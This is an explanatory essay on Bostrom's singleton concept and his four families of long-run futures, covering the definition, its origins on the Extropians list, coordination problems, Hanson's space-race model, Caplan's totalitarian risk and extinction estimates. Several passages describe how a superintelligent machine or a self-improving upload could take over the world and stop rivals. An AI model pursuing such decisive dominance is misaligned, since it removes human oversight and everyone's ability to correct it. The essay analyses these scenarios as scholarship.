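# Nick Bostrom's "What Is a Singleton?" and "The Future of Humanity"

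## What is a singleton, and where did the idea come from?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level, which nothing inside or outside its domain can displace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and gave it this sense, which he proposed as a tool for thinking about humanity's long-run future. A world government, a machine or a moral code that everybody follows could be a singleton.

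Bostrom was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including extinction. The Institute opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that its parting statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's Faculty of Philosophy.

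Both works date from the Institute's early years. "What Is a Singleton?", a seven-page note on how power might be organised, is dated 2005 and appeared in 2006 in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*. "The Future of Humanity", a longer essay on how far civilization might get, circulated in 2007 and was published in 2009 in two collections on the philosophy of technology. On his website, Bostrom summarises the essay as a discussion of four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

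### The definition

Bostrom names two powers that the top-level agency would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, "including taxation and territorial allocation". Both are abilities, so an agency that never collects a tax can still qualify as long as it could collect one.

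Whether something is a singleton depends on what counts as its domain. Bostrom writes that the universe could contain many singletons at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach.

The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers share the top level, as sovereign states do today. Such worlds are prone to coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. The standard example is an arms race, in which two rivals each build weapons because they would be exposed if only the other did, and both end up poorer and no safer. Neither can fix this alone, and neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to stop unless somebody can enforce it.

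### From a mailing list to a journal

Bostrom says in a footnote that "What Is a Singleton?" is a write-up of informal remarks he published in 2002. The idea dates back to at least 1998. In September of that year, the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about the "singularity", the writer Vernor Vinge's term for the upheaval that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the debate ended with two weeks of open argument on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for enthusiasts of radical technology.

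Bostrom (1998), then at the London School of Economics, defined a singleton in *Re: List of Zone Barriers* (8 September) as "a power which does not face any external competition", limited only by physical nature and by standards it sets for itself. He also stated a "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton will form in the fairly near future. The later singleton hypothesis, that one will form eventually, is much weaker. He mentioned a long, very unfinished paper on the subject.

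In November, Bostrom (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, told the list that he was "still looking for a really good definition" and offered some pointers. A singleton could contain many independent minds, he wrote, and the idea had more to do with "global efficiency". This ruled out, for example, the race to colonize space in Hanson's model, in which competitors burn through resources that all of them could have used better. Asked what a singleton would be efficient for, he answered that the hypothesis did not specify. A singleton could adopt any of a large number of goals, including leaving people free to pursue their own.

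The 1998 definition mentions only competition from outside. Read literally, it might count a power with no foreign rivals as a singleton even if that power were losing a civil war. The 2005 wording rules this out by also requiring the ability to put down internal threats.

Bostrom wrote two papers between the emails and the note. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that unchecked competition might breed out the things people value and that only a singleton could prevent this. A draft circulated in May 2001, but the text now on his website is a revision that cites work from as late as 2009, so it doesn't show how the draft was worded. The companion paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), concerned risks that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

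In the 2002 paper, Bostrom first presents world government as a danger. He imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and then uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect its rule from revolt. Progress might then stop permanently. In another scenario, technology advances, but an intolerant world government decides to realize only a very small part of the good that a more advanced civilization could contain. He suggests that a small group could establish such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field) and could choose its goals.

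The word "singleton" appears in the appendix, not in either passage. The appendix condenses the evolutionary argument into eleven steps, which Bostrom offers as "a suggestive narrative", not a proof. By the tenth step, he concludes that societies would have to steer their own evolution, for instance by taxing those who spend nothing on activities worth having for their own sake. But a society that did this would be at a disadvantage against any neighbour that did not. Steering may therefore work only if one independent agent exists at the highest level of organization, and "we can call such an organization a singleton". In the last step, Bostrom adds that a singleton need not be a monolith, that a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence would both be examples, and that whether one will ever form is an open question.

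These are very probably the "informal remarks" that the footnote mentions without giving a title. The year and the informality fit, and everything in that last step reappears in the note, including the phrase "open question". If so, the word first appeared in print as the name of a remedy, while the same paper discussed the dangers of world rule separately, under other headings. In the note, Bostrom used the term to cover both, writing that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral".

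### What could be a singleton

The familiar examples in Bostrom's list are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. Because the term covers both, it implies little about how the top agency treats anyone.

Two more examples depend on technology that does not exist. One is a friendly superintelligent machine, provided no other entity is strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. The other is a "transcending upload" that achieves world domination. An upload is a human mind copied from a brain into software, and Bostrom had explained in 2002 how one might get so far ahead. An upload could be run faster, given more computing power and redesigned to be more efficient. It might then find further improvements, and each one would make it better at finding the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed at roughly the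 same level, and it could then stop anyone else from uploading.

The remaining examples have no ruler. Sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might all come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense of the word.

A moral code might also spread until it covers the world. Bostrom describes this happening through self-interest, with a code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. While they are few, this matters little to outsiders. Once there are enough of them, and they can tell who complies and penalise those who do not, staying outside becomes a serious disadvantage, so even people with no sympathy for the code have reason to adopt it. If the code is also detailed enough to make world society act in a coordinated, goal-directed way, the result is a singleton.

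Bostrom spends a good part of the note explaining that a singleton could be less controlling than readers tend to assume. It could contain many kinds of agents pursuing unrelated goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policy. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security and otherwise leaving people alone. It might even cultivate diversity if that served its goals. Bostrom calls it a mistake to assume that a singleton would be rigid, inefficient and prone to micromanaging, like a large bureaucracy, though he grants that some possible singletons would be.

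Bostrom gave a concrete example of the quiet version in a 1998 exchange with Peter McCluskey, another member of the list. McCluskey had proposed "noncoercive world government" as the right name for what Bostrom was describing, but thought the phrase sounded odd because nobody could satisfy all the desires involved at once. Bostrom replied on 29 November that freedom from coercion does not mean getting everything one wants. If people lived as uploads, he said, the singleton could arrange their world so that stealing or physically harming one another was impossible, and nobody would need policing.

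An unobtrusive singleton is an attractive idea, but it would only use its power differently, not have less of it. In the revised text of the evolution paper, Bostrom explains that a singleton can permit novelty and experiment because it can still intervene later if some development threatens its constitution. People living under an unobtrusive singleton would be free for as long as its constitution or its restraint protected their freedom.

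### Three cases

The United Nations is far from being a singleton. Its member states keep their own armies, raise their own taxes and govern their own territory, and the UN cannot compel the strongest of them to do anything. Bostrom names it and the League of Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at "limited forms of world government". Even with its own tax and standing army, the UN would not be a singleton as long as one great power, or an alliance of several, could defeat that army, because it would have some control over its domain but not secure supremacy within it.

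Bostrom's definition explicitly excludes a government that rules the whole Earth unopposed while there are independent colonies on Mars, because Earth and Mars could arm against each other just as two states can. The two planets together would form a singleton if the colonies answered to the Earth government, and Earth would be one by itself if the colonies were beyond all causal contact. The definition is less clear for a colony some hundreds of light years away. Such a colony can exchange signals with Earth and so is in causal contact, but neither could do much to the other for centuries, and the note gives no threshold for "within reach".

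A single agency would also need a way to hold together a domain that spans large distances. In the evolution paper, Bostrom suggests giving every colonizer the singleton sends out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, one of which would require that all descendants share the desire. At that scale, a singleton with a government starts to resemble one based on shared values.

The third case is a world of two hundred states, each with its own government, all bound by one enforced code. Whether this world is a singleton depends on what the code covers and how well it holds. A code that only forbids piracy coordinates very little, but one that fixes how many weapons each state may have, settles borders, and obliges all the other states to act together against a violator comes close to providing both of Bostrom's powers, since any state that broke away would face the rest of the world combined.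 Even then, there may be nobody to make new decisions. If a new weapon appears that the code does not mention, the states need some way to reach a common answer, and without one the world is multipolar again. A code therefore seems to qualify only if it includes a procedure for extending itself, though Bostrom does not spell this out.

### Is the definition too broad?

Even though shared values can count as an "agency", the term "singleton" still excludes the present world, any balance of power between rival blocs, a federation whose strong members can leave, and the colonization race that Hanson modelled. It also excludes some kinds of agreement. Two hundred states that each wanted supremacy for themselves would, in one sense, have identical values, and they would fight. Convergence helps only if everyone wants the same *outcome*, so that nobody gains by cheating. Even then, agreement today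 does not supply the power to prevent threats, because a dissenting minority could arise tomorrow. By the standard of the two powers, a civilization of like-minded people is a singleton only if it can also keep itself like-minded, or at least contain those who stop agreeing.

Bostrom's own answer is that all singletons share "one essential property: the ability to solve global coordination problems". He thinks that species with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from species without it, and that this justifies one word for such a mixed collection. The journal's printed abstract gives the same ability as a reason to favour a singleton "of a good type", so it is clearly central to his purpose. It also explains why he regards the concept as much broader than world government, which he calls only one type of singleton among many. (That is slightly loose. The Earth government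 with independent neighbours on Mars is a world government and not a singleton.)

This answer works only if the ability is a strong one, because multipolar worlds solve some global coordination problems too. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that imperfectly enforceable rules may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas a single breach could be fatal with microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild. So the difference must be that a singleton can also handle problems like the second, where one defector is enough to cause a catastrophe.

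Later summaries emphasize different parts of the concept. According to the entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity need only "behave roughly like a coherent agent", which fits the shared-values case well. The *Singleton* entry on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI, emphasizes supremacy, and its examples are an AI that has rapidly improved itself and a world government armed with mind control and surveillance. Both readings have a basis in the note, but supremacy and coherence don't always occur together. A dictator with unbeatable weapons and erratic aims is supreme but not very coherent, and a peaceful world of like-minded states may lack the means to defend its coherence.

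Bostrom defines a singleton by what it can do. If an arrangement must solve global coordination problems to count as a singleton, then "a singleton would solve them" is true by definition and gives no evidence that any particular world republic, treaty or machine would succeed. Bostrom comes close to saying this in the evolution paper, where he allows that every singleton is a monolith in the "trivial sense" of having some mechanism for solving its internal coordination problems. Whether a given institution could acquire and keep such a mechanism is an empirical question.

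## Is a singleton likely, and would it be a good thing?

In his note, Bostrom lists four problems that a good singleton would solve and that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve: arms races, extreme inequality, a wasteful race into space, and evolution in a harmful direction. He weighs these benefits against the danger of a bad singleton. He leans towards thinking that a singleton will form.

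### Arms races, inequality and space

Bostrom adds little to the standard arms race example except that future weapons could cause enormous destruction or even extinction.

The inequality Bostrom has in mind would follow a technological breakthrough. A state, a small elite or one individual might gain a decisive lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. He grants that the winner might then form a singleton, so a singleton is both the danger and the proposed protection. But one set up before anybody had won could have shared the gains more evenly. Because the winner does very well out of this inequality, preventing it is a coordination problem only while nobody knows who will win. At that stage, each party might give up a small chance of owning everything in return for a guaranteed share.

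Bostrom's account of the race into space relies on a model from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards further oases. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty system, so the first seed to arrive keeps it. Colonists vary in what they want, and each colony decides for itself. Eventually, the front of the colonization wave will consist of the descendants of whoever kept up the highest average speed, whatever the first colonists cared about.

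Hanson then works out what colonies must give up to stay at the front. If a colony can launch N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, the colony founds N/A new colonies on average. While N/A is above one, some colonists can pull ahead by leaving a little earlier or flying a little further and accepting fewer descendants. They can do this until N/A falls to one. So at the front, each colony puts everything it has gathered into seeds and founds, on average, one new colony.

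Even so, Hanson thinks the colonists would leave many resources mostly unused, much as a wildfire consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. He offers this as one possible explanation of why astronomers see vast unused resources and no aliens. The colonists would still use up whatever supports rapid growth, and nobody would stay behind to build lasting civilizations.

Bostrom writes that this is what Hanson's model predicts "in the absence of a singleton", which goes further than Hanson's paper. Hanson assumed unenforced property rights and left coordination among colonies to later research. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Selection also may not have time to work. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops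 and so pass through many generations, while settlers who travelled very long distances would pass through few.

A singleton would have to form before space colonization begins. Hanson thinks property rights are especially hard to enforce against colonizing seeds flying at a good fraction of the speed of light, and a singleton would have the same trouble controlling seeds that had already left. In the evolution paper, Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay large-scale colonization until it had the technology to keep its colonists loyal.

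### The evolutionary argument

Harmful evolution matters most to Bostrom's case, because he concludes that *only* a singleton could prevent it. That conclusion depends on evolution going wrong by default. In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom argues only that we have no strong reason to assume it won't.

Bostrom is concerned about what he calls eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who enjoy things like love, games, art and friendship for their own sake. He describes two ways they might be outcompeted. Uploads might replace more and more of their mental functions with modules bought from specialists, first for arithmetic, then for language, then for decisions about their own lives, until the economy is full of intricate structures but contains nobody who can feel anything. Or the workers might stay conscious, but in a world that rewards only non-stop drudgery. He argues that humour and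 art might not survive even as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail, because advanced beings could hire an auditor to inspect and certify their qualities, which may well take fewer resources than writing poetry.

The argument starts from growth. Agents that drop valued but unproductive pursuits have more to spend on expansion, so they outgrow the rest. A simple illustration, which is not Bostrom's, shows how small the difference can be. Two groups start out equal in size. One grows at 5% a year. The other spends some of its resources on music and holidays and grows at 4.5%. After *t* years, the slower group's share of the total is

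1 / (1 + (1.05/1.045)^*t*)

which comes to about 28% after 200 years and under 1% after 1,000. The slower group hasn't shrunk. After 200 years it is more than 6,000 times its original size. Bostrom counts a falling share as a way of being outcompeted all the same, and as a disaster, because the faster group takes up space, sunlight and matter that the others would have put to better use. Nor can such growth go on for ever. Once everything has an owner, the slower group may have to defend its sliver against a rival more than a hundred times its size.

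Bostrom thinks the eudaemonic agents could not stop such competitors from appearing, and calls the idea a "non-starter". Error-correcting codes could prevent random copying mistakes, but new kinds of agent would also come from learning, enhancement and unforeseen combinations of mental modules. Ruling those out might require a completely static society. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

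Bostrom prefers to change the incentives. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind it values, which he calls eudaemonic agents, so that outsourcing continued where it was most useful and these agents could still thrive. He doubts that a free market would achieve this on its own. Richer agents might rob the others or get governments to pass laws in their favour. The eudaemonic agents' own values might drift. Their survival is also a public good, so everyone who wants it has a reason to let somebody else pay for it.

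As in the 2002 appendix, the difficulty is competition from neighbours that have no such policy. In the long run, a country that taxes and subsidises in this way becomes marginal, disappears or repeals the policy, and it may do so early if it foresees the outcome. Selection has moved from agents to countries. A singleton has no rivals at its own level, so the same policy would reduce its output somewhat but would not threaten its existence.

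### Is a singleton the only way?

Bostrom tests the argument in a passage headed "Detour", where he supposes that property rights break down and a general war follows. When two species compete for one niche, the less efficient one usually dies out. But these agents can form alliances, and advanced technology might let them commit permanently to an ally and prove it, perhaps by mind-scanning. Coalitions would then bid for unaligned individuals. Some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the coalition that went on to win, and they would be permanently safe because nobody could change sides afterwards.

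He replies that the winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, and that war would be a destructive and risky way to get one. This is fair, but it depends heavily on agents being able to bind themselves permanently. If they can do so during a war, they can presumably do so before one, and powers with separate governments might then agree to protect what they value without merging.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* looks at such alternatives in detail. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. According to Assadi, three things could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government,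 strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage.

Multilateral coordination sometimes works without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Sovereign states find coordination harder because no one can hold them to their promises. Assadi mentions possible remedies, such as large deposits that a state forfeits if it cheats, or treaty-enforcing robots that rivals build together. But one side could sabotage the robots. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write warhead-inspection software that looked sound but was rigged. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a state could have used it to take credit for dismantling weapons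 it still had.

If such coordination became strong and permanent, Bostrom could call it a singleton. He lists "a stable alliance of leading powers" among the possible singletons, so his claim about what only a singleton can do holds here partly because he defines the term so broadly.

Defensive advantage is an exception, because a community can ignore its rivals and live as it likes if defence is much easier than attack. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands were in this position before ships could reach them. Bostrom could object that the community would still lose the race for unclaimed resources. Assadi's answer is that a group could compete as hard as anyone while there was territory to take, and turn to what it values once it was safe. This weakens the first step of Bostrom's argument, since eudaemonic agents would no longer have to grow more slowly. But they would have to keep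 their values intact for a very long time without acting on them.

Assadi also turns the three conditions into a lower bound. The probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

provided that humanity survives and that nothing else could stop the competition. Assadi puts no numbers in. With even odds at each step, the bound would be one in eight. That is enough to take the danger seriously, though well short of showing that a singleton is necessary.

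### What could go wrong

If a singleton turns bad, Bostrom writes, a whole civilization turns bad rather than just one country, because "all the eggs are in one basket". There would also be no outside societies to help correct it. Today, competitors overtake a country that wrecks its economy, other states may invade or intervene, some of the population may leave, technology filters in from abroad, and reformers can point to societies that do better. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating.

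Bostrom adds two more ordinary costs. Some kinds of singleton would need extra layers of bureaucracy, and the resulting waste might or might not exceed the gains from coordination. Creating a singleton could also be dangerous, above all if one nation tried to do it by force while others were still strong enough to fight. (He notes that trying to *prevent* one could be costly and risky too.)

Bostrom has a partial reply to the problem that a singleton would lack correctives. A good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could move between regions and a failing region could learn from a successful one. This would help against local failures, but much less against a failure at the top. The regions would differ only as far as the top agency allowed, and a singleton that had turned bad would have strong reasons to stop allowing it.

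The economist Bryan Caplan examined that worst case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He asks why totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human behaviour through terror and total control, have not lasted longer. Nazi Germany was defeated in war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks these new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects the view that the systems had simply become unworkable, since they were most secure while millions were starving.

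A regime can shut out such comparisons, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its elite would have no better society to look at and it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. Brain scans that exposed sceptics in the party, or medicine that kept the leader alive indefinitely, might solve the rest of the succession problem.

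Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that he is guessing, and his estimates are not quite consistent. If the risk is 25% under a single government and 5% overall, the chance that the world's countries will merge into one is at most 20%. But in the same chapter he writes that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than even odds, his overall figure should be above 12%. Caplan also acknowledges that he has little historical evidence, since he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point.

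Bostrom objected to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government will begin democratically, and that the danger is what it may become once no free countries remain outside it. Bostrom had also suggested that a nation might subjugate the rest after a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first mover could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do this. Much of the disagreement depends on this point. If Caplan is wrong about it, refusing a democratic world government could allow an undemocratic one to form.

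Caplan also mentions George Orwell's idea that foreign enemies help a totalitarian regime keep up its fervour, which is a point in favour of having no foreign enemies. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's summary at Econlib (2005), made the same point about federation, arguing that a would-be despot would have no external enemy to justify extraordinary powers.

A tyrannical singleton might not even provide the safety that was the reason for having one. Caplan observes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such regimes do better at problems they take seriously and can solve by brute force. Stalin, for example, built nuclear weapons very quickly.

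None of this shows that the present arrangement is safer. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained of a libertarian bias among people who study catastrophic risks and reminded them that "there are also risks of anarchy". Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people are far too quick to claim that it is. Bostrom makes no recommendation. He writes in the evolution paper that even if only a singleton could avert disaster in the end, what to promote now is a separate question.

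### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom thinks the singleton hypothesis, that one will eventually form, "more likely true than not".

Bostrom's first evidence is the long trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and international organisations. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. Assadi finds a similar pattern in biology, where single cells came first, then multicellular organisms, then animals that live in groups, but also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

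Recent history can look like a trend in the opposite direction. The United Nations has grown from 51 founding members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up into independent states. These figures overstate the change, since some later members, such as Sweden and Switzerland, already existed in 1945. Eighty years is also short compared with several thousand. Bostrom warns against judging the question by passing trends in international affairs, and he could add that all these new states joined a world organisation.

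A bigger problem with the trend is that its latest steps differ in kind from the earlier ones, so it doesn't point clearly to a supreme agency. Chiefdoms and nation states could compel their members. As Assadi notes, international institutions mostly can't, and rely on weaker incentives such as access to aid or markets. The European Union has gone further than most, and Caplan judged in 2008 that it had brought Western and Central Europe perhaps halfway to a regional government.

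Bostrom expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control to make a singleton easier to form. He expects wider use of cryptography to make some kinds harder to form, because a central authority can't easily control what it can't read. Cryptography hides messages and payments better than it hides armies or factories, so it would hinder tax collection more than military conquest. It could also help independent powers coordinate, for example by letting a state prove one fact about its forces without revealing the rest. Lie detection would help a world government find rebels, but it would also help rival states trust one another's promises, which would reduce their need for a world government.

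Bostrom mentions two other routes to a singleton. One agency might take a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up. Or support for a singleton might build gradually, perhaps after a catastrophe, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations did after the two world wars. Those cases show that a disaster can lead to a new institution, but even two world wars did not make states give up their armies.

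Bostrom only hints at what may be the best argument for the hypothesis. He writes that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. A multipolar world can turn into a singleton at any time, but a singleton might never turn back. If, for illustration, the chance of a singleton forming were 1% in each century, the chance that one had formed would pass 50% after about 7,000 years and keep rising towards certainty.

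That calculation depends heavily on the word "eventually". The hypothesis sets no date by which a singleton must form, so a world still divided in the year 10,000 would not refute it, though extinction before any singleton had formed would. Someone could accept the hypothesis while thinking a singleton very unlikely within the next thousand years. The long-run figure assumes that civilization survives and that the chance of one forming each century doesn't dwindle, as it might if defence became much easier than attack.

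## What futures did Bostrom set out in 2007, and do his arguments hold?

A singleton can form only if civilization lasts long enough, and *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) discusses how long it might last. Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. They differ in what level technology reaches and whether it stays there, though he warns that a higher level is not necessarily a better one. His main conclusion is that collapse and plateau become less plausible the further ahead one looks, leaving humanity to either die out or change profoundly.

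### Can anyone study the distant future?

Bostrom argues that predictability is a matter of degree. Someone who can't say what will happen may still be able to rule something out, or show that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another. He is partly replying to Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who argued in a paper on nanotechnology that preparing for the future requires resilient institutions and a capacity to learn, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom objects that learning and building resilient institutions also depend on prediction. Experience only helps if its lessons will still apply, and nobody can design a resilient institution without some idea of what it will have to withstand.

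Bostrom adds that the far future can be easier to predict than the near future. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. The example works because the traveller has a destination. History has one only if something pushes it in the same direction whatever happens along the way, and Bostrom suggests that technology might do this.

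### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Bostrom conjectures that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funding decisions affect only the order in which the capabilities arrive. In a footnote he compares research to pouring sand into a large box, which will fill if you keep pouring, although where you pour determines where the sand piles up along the way.

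He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues.

The sand analogy makes it easy to overlook deliberate restraint, since nothing in the box keeps sand out of a corner. A world that permanently banned one line of research and allowed the rest would be a counterexample, provided that no other route led to the same capability. Bostrom expects general progress to make neglected technologies so easy to develop that a tiny effort will be enough, so the ban would have to stop even tiny efforts everywhere, permanently. Very few institutions could enforce such a ban, though a singleton might.

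The conjecture is also hard to test, because it has no deadline and people could argue about whether an apparent exception was "important" or "basic". Bostrom doesn't insist that it is strictly true, and he distinguishes having a capability from using it. He recommends finding out what is possible through what the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which uses simulation and established physics to study systems that nobody can build yet.

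### Extinction

Bostrom defines extinction as humanity dying out without successors, and he considers the next 100,000 years. He thinks the greatest risks come from human activity. Humanity has survived volcanoes and asteroids for tens of thousands of years, but engineered viruses and superintelligent machines would be new.

Bostrom cites several estimates of the risk to humanity's survival. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the odds of surviving the 21st century at no better than even. The legal scholar Richard Posner called the risk "significant" but gave no number. Bostrom himself had suggested in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster, over any length of time, below 25%.

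These figures don't measure the same thing. Spread evenly, Leslie's 30% comes to about 7% a century, far below Rees's 50%. Leslie's figure also rests partly on the "Doomsday argument", which uses controversial probabilistic reasoning to raise the estimated chance of early extinction. Bostrom's 25% includes disasters that people would survive, and he isn't consistent about its time limit. In 2009 he also published a different, much shorter chapter called "The Future of Humanity", in Blackwell's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*. That chapter applies the 25% to this century, which is a much stronger claim.

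Bostrom warns that publication bias may explain why the estimates are so alarming, since scholars who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. He still finds it noteworthy that those who have studied the matter seriously agree that the risk is substantial. But the bias he describes would produce the same agreement, and he counts only about three serious books and one major paper, which is his own. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, cited an informal poll of mainly academic experts whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 19%. A poll is a slightly better guide because it can include people who haven't written a book on the subject, but these respondents worked on catastrophic risks, and he cautions that they may not represent experts more widely.

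### Recurrent collapse

Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies have carried on. Bostrom asks what would follow a global collapse. If the survivors could never rebuild, that would be an existential disaster, but he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would permanently prevent rebuilding. If they did rebuild, the new civilization might last, die out or collapse again. Only an indefinite cycle of collapse and recovery belongs in the family of scenarios he calls "recurrent collapse".

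The cause of such a series must bring down every advanced civilization, including those that have learned from the ruins of earlier ones, without ever killing everybody. Bad luck or a correctable mistake wouldn't be enough, because sooner or later some civilization would escape it. Nuclear war, for example, could destroy one civilization after another, but one lasting peace or one war without survivors would end the cycle.

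Bostrom added another difficulty in 2013. If long series of collapse and recovery were common, with similar populations in each cycle, most people would live in later cycles, so it would be odd for us to be in the first.

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) look more closely at whether survivors would rebuild, treating farming and industry separately. They think farming would probably survive or return, since survivors would have productive crops and livestock and would know that farming works. But it might have to wait for the right climate, because people developed it only in the unusually stable, warm period of the last 10,000 years.

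Baum and colleagues are much less sure that industry would return. It has started only once, in Britain, while China, Greece, India and Rome had advanced agricultural societies and large trading networks without industrializing. Survivors would also find the cheapest fossil fuels already burned. But they could use water power, and they could recover metal from ruined cities without mining and smelting ore. In a sketch they call tentative, Baum and colleagues give roughly equal probabilities to industry returning and never returning once it has been lost.

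Rodriguez (2022) is more hopeful in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (now labeled "outdated research" in its title). She concludes that survivors could industrialize again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. A single industrial revolution is very little evidence for either view, so Bostrom's confidence about rebuilding looks premature.

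Baum and colleagues also expect that successive civilizations would tend to be smaller as fossil fuels run down, though they warn that nobody can be confident about this. Each peak would then be lower than the last, and the series might end in permanent farming villages. That future does not clearly fit any of the four families, since it is neither an endless cycle nor a plateau at or above the present level.

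### Plateau

Bostrom quickly dismisses the idea that development will stop near its 2007 level. At the growth rate of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100, and it would be strange if such rapid change had just ended. He gives more attention to the possibility that development will level off at a somewhat higher level, and considers three explanations for why it might.

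Physical limits are the easiest obstacle to reject, because the known laws of physics seem to permit a posthuman civilization. Difficulty is a more plausible obstacle, but a long series of hard steps would not be enough, because people with unlimited time could work through them one by one. The obstacle would have to be something like a system so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. It would also have to block every route, whether through biotechnology, nanotechnology or artificial intelligence, and Bostrom thinks that unlikely.

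The chance that all three routes are impassable depends on whether they share an obstacle, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. If each had an independent one-half chance of being impassable, the chance that all three were would be one in eight. If they all depended on solving the same problem, it could be as high as one half.

The last explanation is that humanity might choose to stop. He lists four hurdles:

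- Enough people would have to turn against technology to halt a process that looks unstoppable.
- The decision would have to bind everyone, so that no country or underground movement could continue the research.
- It would have to hold for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
- Whatever achieved all this must not itself create a posthuman condition, as worldwide mind control might.

### Posthumanity

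In ordinary use, "posthuman" suggests altered bodies or minds. Bostrom uses it for any condition that passes at least one of six tests:

- a population above one trillion
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of people with cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time
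- psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

He admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary. It is also generous, since one test is enough. If the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007 had gone on multiplying at 1% a year, there would be a trillion after about 500 years, and they could all be as short-lived and unhappy as anyone today. (Nobody expects this, as population growth is slowing.)

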